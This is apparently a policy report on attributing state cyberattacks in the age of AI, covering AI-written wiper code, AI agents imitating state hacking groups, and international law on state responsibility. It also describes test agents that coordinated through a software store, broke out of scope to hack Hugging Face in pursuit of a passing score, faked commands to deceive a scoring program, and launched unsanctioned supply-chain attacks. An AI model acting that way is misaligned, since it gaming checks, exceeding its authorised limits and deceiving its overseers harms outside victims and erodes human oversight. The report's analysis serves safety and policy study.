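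The UK government was less careful in describing the damage. Its *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska instead describes a plant that supplies heat to about that many people, and concludes that Poland's power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

### The attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

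Attackers hit a second, smaller heat plant on the same morning, but nobody recognised it as an attack at the time. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down during maintenance over the Christmas period. The plant supplies about 50,000 people, who never lost their heating. Its operators blamed a contractor, began restoring the systems within about two hours and reported the problem for information only.

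CERT Polska looked into this low-priority report because of its date. The investigation took more than three months. The intruders had taken over a wind farm's firewall and used it to reach the plant through a private mobile data network that the energy companies assumed was safe. They spent 11 days studying the plant. Afterwards they reset or corrupted the devices along their route to destroy the evidence. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran old software that kept its logs through a factory reset.

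According to The Record, CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published on 8 August 2026, doesn't attribute the attack on this plant to anyone. The route through the wind farm connects this attack to the others, which governments have blamed on the FSB. But if this plant had been the only target that day, the shutdown would probably still be blamed on a contractor's mistake. Attribution can't begin until somebody suspects an attack, so a saboteur who wants to stay anonymous may be better off making the attack look like an accident than like another country's work.

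### How much a clue is worth

The attackers in Poland also left the clearest real example so far of AI removing a clue. At the manufacturing company, they destroyed files with a different program, which CERT Polska calls LazyWiper. The function that overwrote the files differed in style from the rest of the script, contained comments that made no sense, and used a method that looked faster than overwriting whole files but was much slower. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the script, and that the script was useless for attribution because it had no distinctive features. Investigators may recognise a programmer's personal habits in code, but everyone who uses the same model gets code with the same habits.

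Bayes' rule shows what such a loss does to a case. It says how far a piece of evidence $E$ should change the odds that a suspect is guilty:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid E)}{P(\text{innocent} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{guilty})}{P(E \mid \text{innocent})}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the clue, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if someone else is. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 4 that a suspect is guilty, a probability of 20 per cent. They then find a style of code that had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the suspect did it and a 4 per cent chance if someone else did. The clue multiplies the odds by 20, making them 20 to 4, a probability of 83 per cent.

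Suppose that many groups write their code with the same AI tool. The suspect would still produce this style 80 per cent of the time, but others would now do so 40 per cent of the time. The factor falls to 2, and the probability of guilt falls to 33 per cent. An independent clue with a factor of 10, such as a payment for one of the servers, brings the probability back to 83 per cent.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds of guilt | Probability |
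|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Code style, if few others share it | 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Code style, if many share an AI tool | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Shared code style and an independent clue | 2 × 10 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such factors for real groups. But the example shows how shared AI tools can lead to false accusations as well as unsolved cases. Because the code looks the same before and after everyone adopts the tool, an investigator who doesn't know about the tool will go on treating the clue as worth 20, and may confidently accuse an innocent country.

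The multiplication also works only if the clues are independent. If one AI tool both wrote the code and chose the order of the commands, a similarity in the commands adds almost nothing to a similarity in the code. Likewise, two companies' analyses of the same malware sample are not independent evidence.

A clue that points to a suspect can count in the suspect's favour. If a careful suspect would leave an obvious trace 30 per cent of the time, and somebody trying to frame the suspect would plant it 60 per cent of the time, finding the trace halves the odds of guilt. A 20 per cent probability of guilt then drops to 11 per cent. The header in Olympic Destroyer became evidence in the suspect's favour once Kaspersky saw that it had been copied.

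### AI agents that imitate state hackers

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could copy the behaviour of known groups. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled group that stays in its victims' networks, often for a state. The paper's subtitle refers to the "collapse" of attribution based on tactics, techniques and procedures, the habits that investigators use to tell groups apart.

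The researchers had an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five hacking groups: Lazarus, one Chinese group and three Russian groups, including Sandworm. For each group, they gave the agent a description of several thousand tokens, based on the group's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The agent then attacked a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. One range represented a technology company, and the other a hospital and a government agency in a military exercise. A second agent, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, had half an hour to prepare the defence. They tested each group on both ranges against both defenders, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

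The attacker took full control of between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network, and the researchers counted all ten as wins for the attacker. They counted none of the ten runs on the military network as wins, because barriers between the parts of that network stopped the agents near the edge. The wins include a run in which the attacker controlled only two firewalls, and the losses include one in which it took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

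Balassone and colleagues could see no difference between the five groups at the start of an attack, when every agent scanned the network, looked for services and guessed passwords. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, where the agents got further, they also took over the defender's own monitoring software and used it to control machines, although no group's description included this technique. The share of techniques used on that network that appeared in the catalogue's profile of the imitated group ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus to 80 per cent for APT29, a Russian foreign intelligence group.

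Balassone and colleagues conclude that an agent's activity could plausibly be mistaken for that of the group it imitates, and that anyone with access to a good model can now carry out a false-flag operation. Their experiment doesn't show this, because nobody gave the attack records to analysts who didn't know which group the agent was imitating and asked them to name it. The AI model that carried out the attacks also drafted the reports on them, and a person who knew the set-up checked the drafts.

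The matching figures also lack a comparison. If an agent imitating a Russian group matches that group's profile at 71 per cent, we also need to know whether it matches the Chinese group's profile at 20 or 65 per cent. At 65 per cent, the imitation would give investigators almost no reason to suspect Russia in particular. Balassone and colleagues don't report such figures, but their tables suggest a lot of overlap. They name one late-stage technique each as typical of three of the groups, and all three techniques also appeared in runs that imitated other groups. The agents used at most about a third of the techniques in a profile. Balassone and colleagues write at one point that the agents' behaviour bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles and was "too generic" to identify anyone. Generic behaviour makes it hard to name a culprit, but unlike successful impersonation, it doesn't frame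 Russia.

Investigators also do not lose much at the early stages. Human intruders scan networks and guess passwords too, so these actions never gave investigators much reason to name a state. Some similarity was inevitable because one model carried out all the attacks with the same tools and starting instructions. Two states that used different models and wrote their own tools might be easier to tell apart.

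Most importantly, the test left out the kind of evidence that investigators used to solve the real cases. The agents wrote no malware of their own, sent almost no phishing emails and rarely hid their traces. They started from a machine that the researchers had provided, so there were no rented servers or hacked routers to trace. In Poland, CERT Polska identified Static Tundra from this kind of infrastructure, and gave little weight to a familiar Sandworm technique because other groups could have used it.

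The paper declares no competing interests, although several of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity, and one works for the company that supplied the simulated networks. The measurements may still be sound, and the paper acknowledges that it used only one attacking model. A more convincing test would give experienced analysts a mix of records from real intrusions, AI imitations, and attacks by AI without being assigned a group to imitate, and ask them to name the culprit in each. The most interesting measure would be how often they confidently picked the wrong country.

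### What the operators told the model

An AI agent needs instructions, and the company that runs the model may keep them. Ordinary traces show what an intruder did, but a record of the conversation can also show what the operator wanted, which targets came next and which results disappointed the operator. The company's account records can add payments, connection addresses and working hours. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese campaign from 2025, rested on such records. OpenAI's case against the user linked to Chinese law enforcement was stronger in one respect, because the user had asked ChatGPT to polish the operation's progress reports, which are internal documents that investigators seldom see.

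Investigators have reason to be as suspicious of these records as of any other clue. The operators of GTG-1002 lied to the model about who they were. A Russian officer could write all his prompts in Farsi or use a stolen account. Theft of access keys for AI models is already common. Outsiders also have to trust the company, which seldom publishes the conversations and may prefer to blame some states rather than others.

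Open-weight models remove much of this evidence, because a government can run them on its own computers, but some can remain. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that got its commands from an open-weight Chinese model while running on the victim's machine. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a GRU group. The operators used a copy of the model that an American company hosted, so that company had a record of the requests, and the malware had to carry access keys that investigators could find.

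Agents also keep written notes. In the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, the operator told the agents to save what they learned about each machine in files for their teammates. A real agent that works for days needs some memory like this, and anyone who seizes or breaks into the attackers' server can read it. Investigators recovered Vapor Panda's transcripts in roughly this way.

A careful intelligence service would run its own models in its own data centre and delete the notes they make. The US Army wants its planned AI agents to erase themselves. So the new evidence from AI systems will mostly expose contractors, criminals and officers in a hurry, and make careful states look less active than they are.

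### Passports, leaks and informants

Investigators identify many sponsors through people rather than computers. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used leaked Russian databases to examine the two suspects' passports. As de Buchet recounts, it found that the GRU had for nearly a decade given its officers passports with consecutive numbers. Reporters then looked for similar numbers in other cases, which exposed officers who had nothing to do with Salisbury and connected several more operations to the GRU.

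Spies can get even closer to the people behind an operation. In January 2018, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the programme Nieuwsuur reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into APT29's network in 2014. It had also taken over a security camera in the corridor outside the group's office, so it could see who came to work. Using another group's code would not have hidden these people from the camera. The best evidence about Stuxnet's sponsors also came from people, who talked to reporters.

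If AI agents replace most of the people in an operation, fewer people are left who could make a mistake, be traced through a passport or leak to journalists. Suppose that each person who knows about an operation has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 64 per cent. With 5, it is about 10 per cent. Reducing the number of people involved may be the most important way AI could help a state stay hidden, and experiments on simulated networks can't measure this effect.

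The saving is probably smaller than the example suggests. Somebody has to build the agents, pay for the data centre and brief the officials who approve the programme. A single leak could also expose hundreds of operations. A journalist obtained the documents on the US Army's planned hacking agents before anyone outside the programme had seen a working agent.

### Whether a state still needs to be believed

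Scholars disagree about how much exposure matters. De Buchet reports that some expected covert action to lose its value as plausible denial became harder. In 2018, Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued instead that many covert operations are a kind of performance, in which the sponsor is fairly obvious but never admits its role. This leaves the victim unsure how to respond and can frighten its public, who start to suspect a foreign state whenever the power goes out.

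De Buchet applies this to Russia. Since 2022 its services have hired amateurs over the internet for arson and similar jobs in Europe, which allows more attacks but makes them easier to trace. She argues that untraced operations cause confusion, while traced ones make Russia look powerful. AI agents could bring the same trade-off to attacks on computer networks. The users of ARTEX accepted a lot of easily detected activity to reach hundreds of targets.

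The argument that the sponsor gains whether or not it gets caught seems too convenient. If exposure helped Russia, the attackers in Poland would hardly have tried so hard to destroy the logs. De Buchet herself thinks that exposure has brought European governments together, and the sanctions of July 2026 fit that view. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls them the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions. But they came more than half a year late, and it isn't clear that asset freezes and travel bans do much to deter intelligence officers who rarely go abroad.

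The choice also depends on the operation's purpose. A government trying to intimidate its neighbour needs the neighbour to guess who did it, while one falsifying a weapons simulation needs the engineers to suspect nobody. Michael Poznansky, cited by De Buchet, found that leaders are more cautious about covert action in countries where many people have phones and internet access, because they fear exposure. Their caution suggests that exposure is often harmful.

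### How long an operation can stay untraced

Sabotage can be only partly "without detectable attribution", because suspicion, expert agreement and formal accusation come at different times, and some may never come.

| Operation | Date of attack | First public accusation or link to a state | Formal accusation by Western governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | 2005 or later | April 2026, by inference | None |
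| NotPetya | June 2017 | Within days, by Ukraine | February 2018 |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | About two weeks, by unnamed US officials | October 2020 |
| Poland, wind and solar farms and large heat plant | December 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | December 2025 | Linked to the other attacks in August 2026 | None for this plant |

How long a saboteur needs secrecy depends on the plan. An operation that disables communications just before an invasion has to stay hidden for only a few days, while a secret loyalty in a rival's AI model has to stay hidden for as long as the rival uses the model. An AI agent that delays attribution from one day to one week would greatly help the first operation but be of little use to the second.

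AI could lengthen these delays by making code and techniques less distinctive, as with LazyWiper, and by reducing the number of people who know about an operation. It could also shorten them by helping investigators search logs and analyse malware. Investigators would be unwise to rely on it to identify the state responsible, because Mezzi and colleagues, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found that language models give inconsistent and overconfident answers when they analyse cyber threats.

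Logs that attackers erase in the first hour are usually gone for good, and investigators would have had no leads at the second Polish plant without one outdated router. But files that survive can become more informative as tools improve and other secrets leak. More than a decade after fast16 was built, its investigators relied on a leaked list and help from AI, which the malware's builders could hardly have planned for.

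## Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered, and who answers for them

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A government whose military AI agent did this to another country would probably be legally responsible. The victim would still have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

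### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving each agent a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, so many were probably impossible.

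Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in the store from which they downloaded software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

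Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also read a log of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to get past it, which led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs.

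On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. The next day the agents began running commands on the company's servers. Starting from one machine, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions that it could recover.

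The instructions had limited the agents to the specified flaw. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined in because they expected it to help the other agents. At least one refused, reasoning that the plan was malicious. A reader quotes that reasoning under the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

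The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Both organizations had the agents' recorded reasoning, which the victim of a foreign operation would almost never have. METR also warns that it had only six days on site and left most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

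### How long it took to learn whose agents they were

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The company had established that autonomous agents were responsible but did not know which model they ran on, and it had reported the case to the police. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged agents misbehaving inside the company's own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Linking the attack to OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent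 days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own from the server name, but it could hardly have found out without help that nobody had ordered the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, which matter in deciding who is to blame. In May, agents had used the same software store to exchange notes and reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the store with administrator rights. OpenAI shut the store down, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

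### Two British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of a government department, had a similar incident in July. It was testing agents on a simulated network and had deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the agents acted against "real people and organisations", though UK AISI knew of no actual harm. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

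The instructions had listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. OpenAI notes that UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the result entirely unsurprising because UK AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

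The second test took place entirely in simulation. In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks, which nobody had requested, tamper with software that other people rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters off.

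OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in the tasks they set and the opportunities they gave the models to exceed their limits. A government that buys an agent should therefore be wary of a supplier's claim that the agent stays within its authorised limits.

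### What this means for agents run by governments

These cases show that an agent can attack an outsider without an order, even when its instructions restrict what it may do. We can't infer from them how often a military agent would do so, because ExploitGym's impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating and the models lacked the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its ordinary products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

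An army could write equally careful instructions, but it would have to leave out filters that block hacking. Its agents would also face some impossible tasks, since some enemy networks are too well defended to enter by the approved route. The agents in OpenAI's tests were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and an army would presumably want persistent agents.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, so they are a poor guide to how an agent with a national objective would choose its victims. They copied data and changed some code but didn't set out to damage anything. An attack that nobody ordered is also hard to define when an agent has a standing objective such as "keep our country ahead". An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's planned hacking agent, exceeds its orders if it attacks something outside its target list, but an agent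 without a list could attack a rival's factory while following its instructions literally.

### When an agent's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out most of the relevant rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. International courts treat the articles discussed here as customary law, which binds every state, even though the Articles are not a treaty.

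Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official role counts as the state's conduct. Armies, ministries and intelligence agencies are organs. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1929, for example, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, by two Mexican officers who had tried and failed to extort money from him. Nobody had ordered it, but the officers had used their position to carry it out.

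Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court held that this did not make their abuses American conduct. In the Tadić case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, which requires only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007, so effective control is the safer guide.

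A state can also break the law through inaction. In 1949 the same court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than 40 British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. This duty requires only reasonable efforts, not success, and some governments doubt that it binds them in cyberspace.

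### A military agent, a contractor's agent and a laboratory's agent

Suppose an army's cyber unit sends an agent to disable a radar station, and the agent shuts down a hospital in the same country. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that Article 4 makes the state responsible whether a person or a machine performed the act. This seems right, because the agent is equipment and the state organ is the unit that released it. Even if the agent were compared to a disobedient soldier, Article 7 would lead to the same result.

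Whether the state broke a rule is a separate question. Some rules require intent, and lawyers disagree about whether an accident can count as a use of force. A state can also plead force majeure under Article 23 if an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. But this excuse fails if the state accepted the risk, as a government that releases an autonomous hacking agent arguably does. The UK came close to this situation in July. If one of UK AISI's agents had damaged a foreign hospital during the test, the UK could not have escaped responsibility by saying it was only a test.

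The contractor's agent is a harder case. If the law gives the company official powers, as it does for some private prison guards, Article 5 treats it much like an organ of the state. Otherwise Article 8 applies, and the result depends on what the government asked for. If it ordered the attack on the hospital, the attack is attributable to the state. If it ordered only the attack on the radar, the test in the Commission's commentary is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control, it would be responsible even though the contractor ignored its instructions.

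The effective-control test gives governments a reason to delegate more. An official who approves every step of an operation probably has effective control, while one who only gives a contractor a goal and a budget may not. A government that wants to avoid responsibility could therefore choose a more autonomous agent run by a more distant company, even though that combination is the most likely to go wrong.

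The law of war has a similar gap for individuals. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the usual test is whether they caused the harm "in one causal step". Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that a civilian who sets up an autonomous hacking system and leaves it to run doesn't meet this test, because the system makes the harmful decisions later. The test would then treat that person like a weapons researcher. Someone who lays a mine does meet it, however long the delay, because, they say, the mine only carries out what its owner already decided. Their explanation works well for an agent with a broad goal but much less well for one with a single target.

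In the third case, a private laboratory's agent attacks a foreign hospital during a test that no government requested. The attack counts as the conduct of the laboratory's home state only if that state later adopts it as its own. The state could still be responsible for failing to stop the attack, but only if it knew, or perhaps should have known, about it. OpenAI didn't know until a week after its agents had lost access to Hugging Face, so the US government could hardly have acted in time. Ignorance may be a weaker defence next time, because governments now know that agents can escape such tests. The hospital could sue the company, but the hospital's government would have little to claim from the United States.

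### A framework with three levels

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a proposal from October 2026, divides responsibility into three findings. The technical finding identifies the state whose system acted, and the operational finding identifies the unit or commander who deployed it. The command finding establishes whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out. The paper tests this approach on three operations, including Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that gained hidden access to US infrastructure.

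| Operation | Whose system acted | Who deployed it | What the commander knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong evidence | Not established | Not established |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak evidence | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

Separating these findings is useful because investigators can be sure of the first while knowing nothing about the third. But the examples hardly test the framework on AI agents. The paper calls Volt Typhoon AI-driven, citing only a US government advisory about hackers who used tools already on their victims' systems.

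The operational finding also requires a record of the decision to deploy, which the responsible state will normally keep secret. In the paper, NotPetya's deployment counts as undocumented despite the US indictment. Under Article 4, it is enough to show that some organ of the state carried out the attack, so the law doesn't require a victim to wait for all three findings.

The command finding borrows a rule about the guilt of individual commanders whose subordinates commit crimes. The rule fits an AI agent awkwardly, because software can't commit a crime, and a state can be responsible even when no commander is guilty. Another problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the Yugoslav tribunal held in the Blaškić case that a commander's awareness of some risk, however low, was not enough for guilt. Warnings like OpenAI's in June and early July might be enough. A commander who restarted an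 agent a few days after it had seized control of a server would be much harder to excuse than one who had only read that AI agents are unpredictable.

### When an accident looks like an attack

The Hugging Face attack had several features that investigators normally take as signs of intent. The agents used stolen credentials, sent traffic through other organisations' computers, encrypted some of the data they took and gave a malicious code change a harmless description. They did all this to beat a test, but to the victim it would look like a professional operation.

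A government might also deny responsibility sincerely and be wrong. If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, it would probably have said no. A government in that position would have to take back its denial three days later, and a rival would have good reason to think the denial had been a lie.

Governments have misjudged or doubted accidents before. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists, the United States apologised and blamed faulty maps, but the Chinese government was not convinced. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan and admitted it only two days later. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not retaliate. That was a single missile that hurt nobody, though, and a government would find it much harder to explain an AI agent that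 had spent two days moving through a power company's network.

International law only mildly discourages hasty retaliation. A victim state may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make a responsible state stop or pay compensation. If the victim targets the wrong state, or no state was responsible, the countermeasures are unlawful. A government that believes its grid is under attack may accept the risk of breaking the law.

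### When an attack passes for an accident

A guilty government has good reason to claim that its agent exceeded its instructions, and the incidents of 2026 make that claim more believable. The excuse does little to reduce the state's legal responsibility, but it may persuade the victim's allies not to join in sanctions. In one of Payne's nuclear wargames, a model planned to use a real accident as cover for a deliberate move. A government could also make the excuse nearly true by giving an agent a goal it could reach only through an attack and deliberately not monitoring it.

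Nayak and colleagues' draft treaty text could make the excuse work in law as well. It would let a state escape responsibility by showing that the agent acted outside its programmed limits and that the state's control over it had exceeded a threshold when it was deployed. The state's control is a score from 0 to 1, based on how well it understands, predicts, can stop, has time to stop and can audit the agent. With the weights they suggest, the threshold is

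$$M^{*} = 0.7\,\pi + 0.28$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the most civilian-looking target on the agent's list really is civilian. For a hospital, $\pi$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.98, which even their imaginary well-run system misses with a score of 0.91. For a military base with a $\pi$ of 0.1, the threshold is only 0.35, and Stuxnet passes with 0.44. So if a state authorises an attack on a base and the agent wanders into a hospital, the state has a good chance of escaping responsibility. Article 7 rejects that defence for disobedient soldiers, and it is hard to see why software should get better treatment. (Nayak and colleagues say that their numbers are only illustrative.)

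A government's claim that an incident was an accident provides almost no evidence by itself, because guilty and innocent governments would both make it. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If an innocent government would claim an accident 95 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent of the time, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 51 per cent. Complete logs that match the victim's own records would be much stronger evidence. If an innocent government could produce them 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one could forge them 8 per cent of the time, they would raise the probability from 50 to 91 per cent.

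The choice of victims is another clue to whether anyone ordered an attack. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, as one might expect of agents pursuing a test score. If a country's supposed accidents only ever harmed its rivals, others would be right to suspect that they were deliberate. This clue is not decisive, because NotPetya, a deliberate attack attributed to Russia, also hit Russian companies.

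Somebody trustworthy would have to examine the logs. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR's own access was limited because OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. One LessWrong commenter wanted the kind of access that US investigators have after plane crashes. Few governments would give a rival anything close to that level of access to a secret military agent. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicly described the attack as a result of the company's testing, but Australia is an American ally and had little reason to doubt the company's account.

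A record made before anything goes wrong would be harder to fake. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation, including its targets and foreseeable side effects. If an agent later exceeded its orders, the committee could confirm what the government had approved. But of the six national oversight bodies in the paper, at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice now, and only for operations by intelligence agencies. A foreign victim also might not believe a committee of the attacker's own legislators.

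The agents can also spoil the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained commands the agents had faked to test whether they could deceive the scoring program. All the fakes it found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent attacked the wrong country and then erased itself as planned, it would destroy most of the evidence that the attack was an accident.

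## Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects as a form of deterrence

Some strategists want governments to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, so that no country dares to build a system that would let it dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival's system was finished, to prevent its completion rather than to retaliate.

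### The argument and the escalation ladder

The proposal is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could build it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

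A country that controlled the AI its project produced might use it to invent weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or insiders could still reach it.

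They arrange the possible responses as a ladder from spying to war. The last column below, which this report adds, shows what a victim would probably know at each step.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing weights | At most that something went wrong |
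| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants | That someone attacked, but perhaps not who |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Usually who attacked |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Who attacked and why |

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that this standoff will arise by default, without a treaty, because any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its AI project. They also recommend that governments stabilise the standoff by telling one another what they would respond to and how, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and preventing chips from being smuggled to regimes that might ignore the threat. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union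 agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The standoff is meant to gain time rather than last for decades.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates how likely such deterrence is to work, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements. They also leave out the most complete success deterrence could have, in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing and China never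 attacks, because the second condition requires actual sabotage.

### Whether rivals can see a bid coming

A state can stop a rival's bid for dominance only if it notices the bid in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than American ones. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories to watch. Each government also has a reason to spread false information that understates its own progress. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal it.

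Arnold fears false alarms as much as undetected bids for superintelligence. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. If each side expects the other to make such a mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

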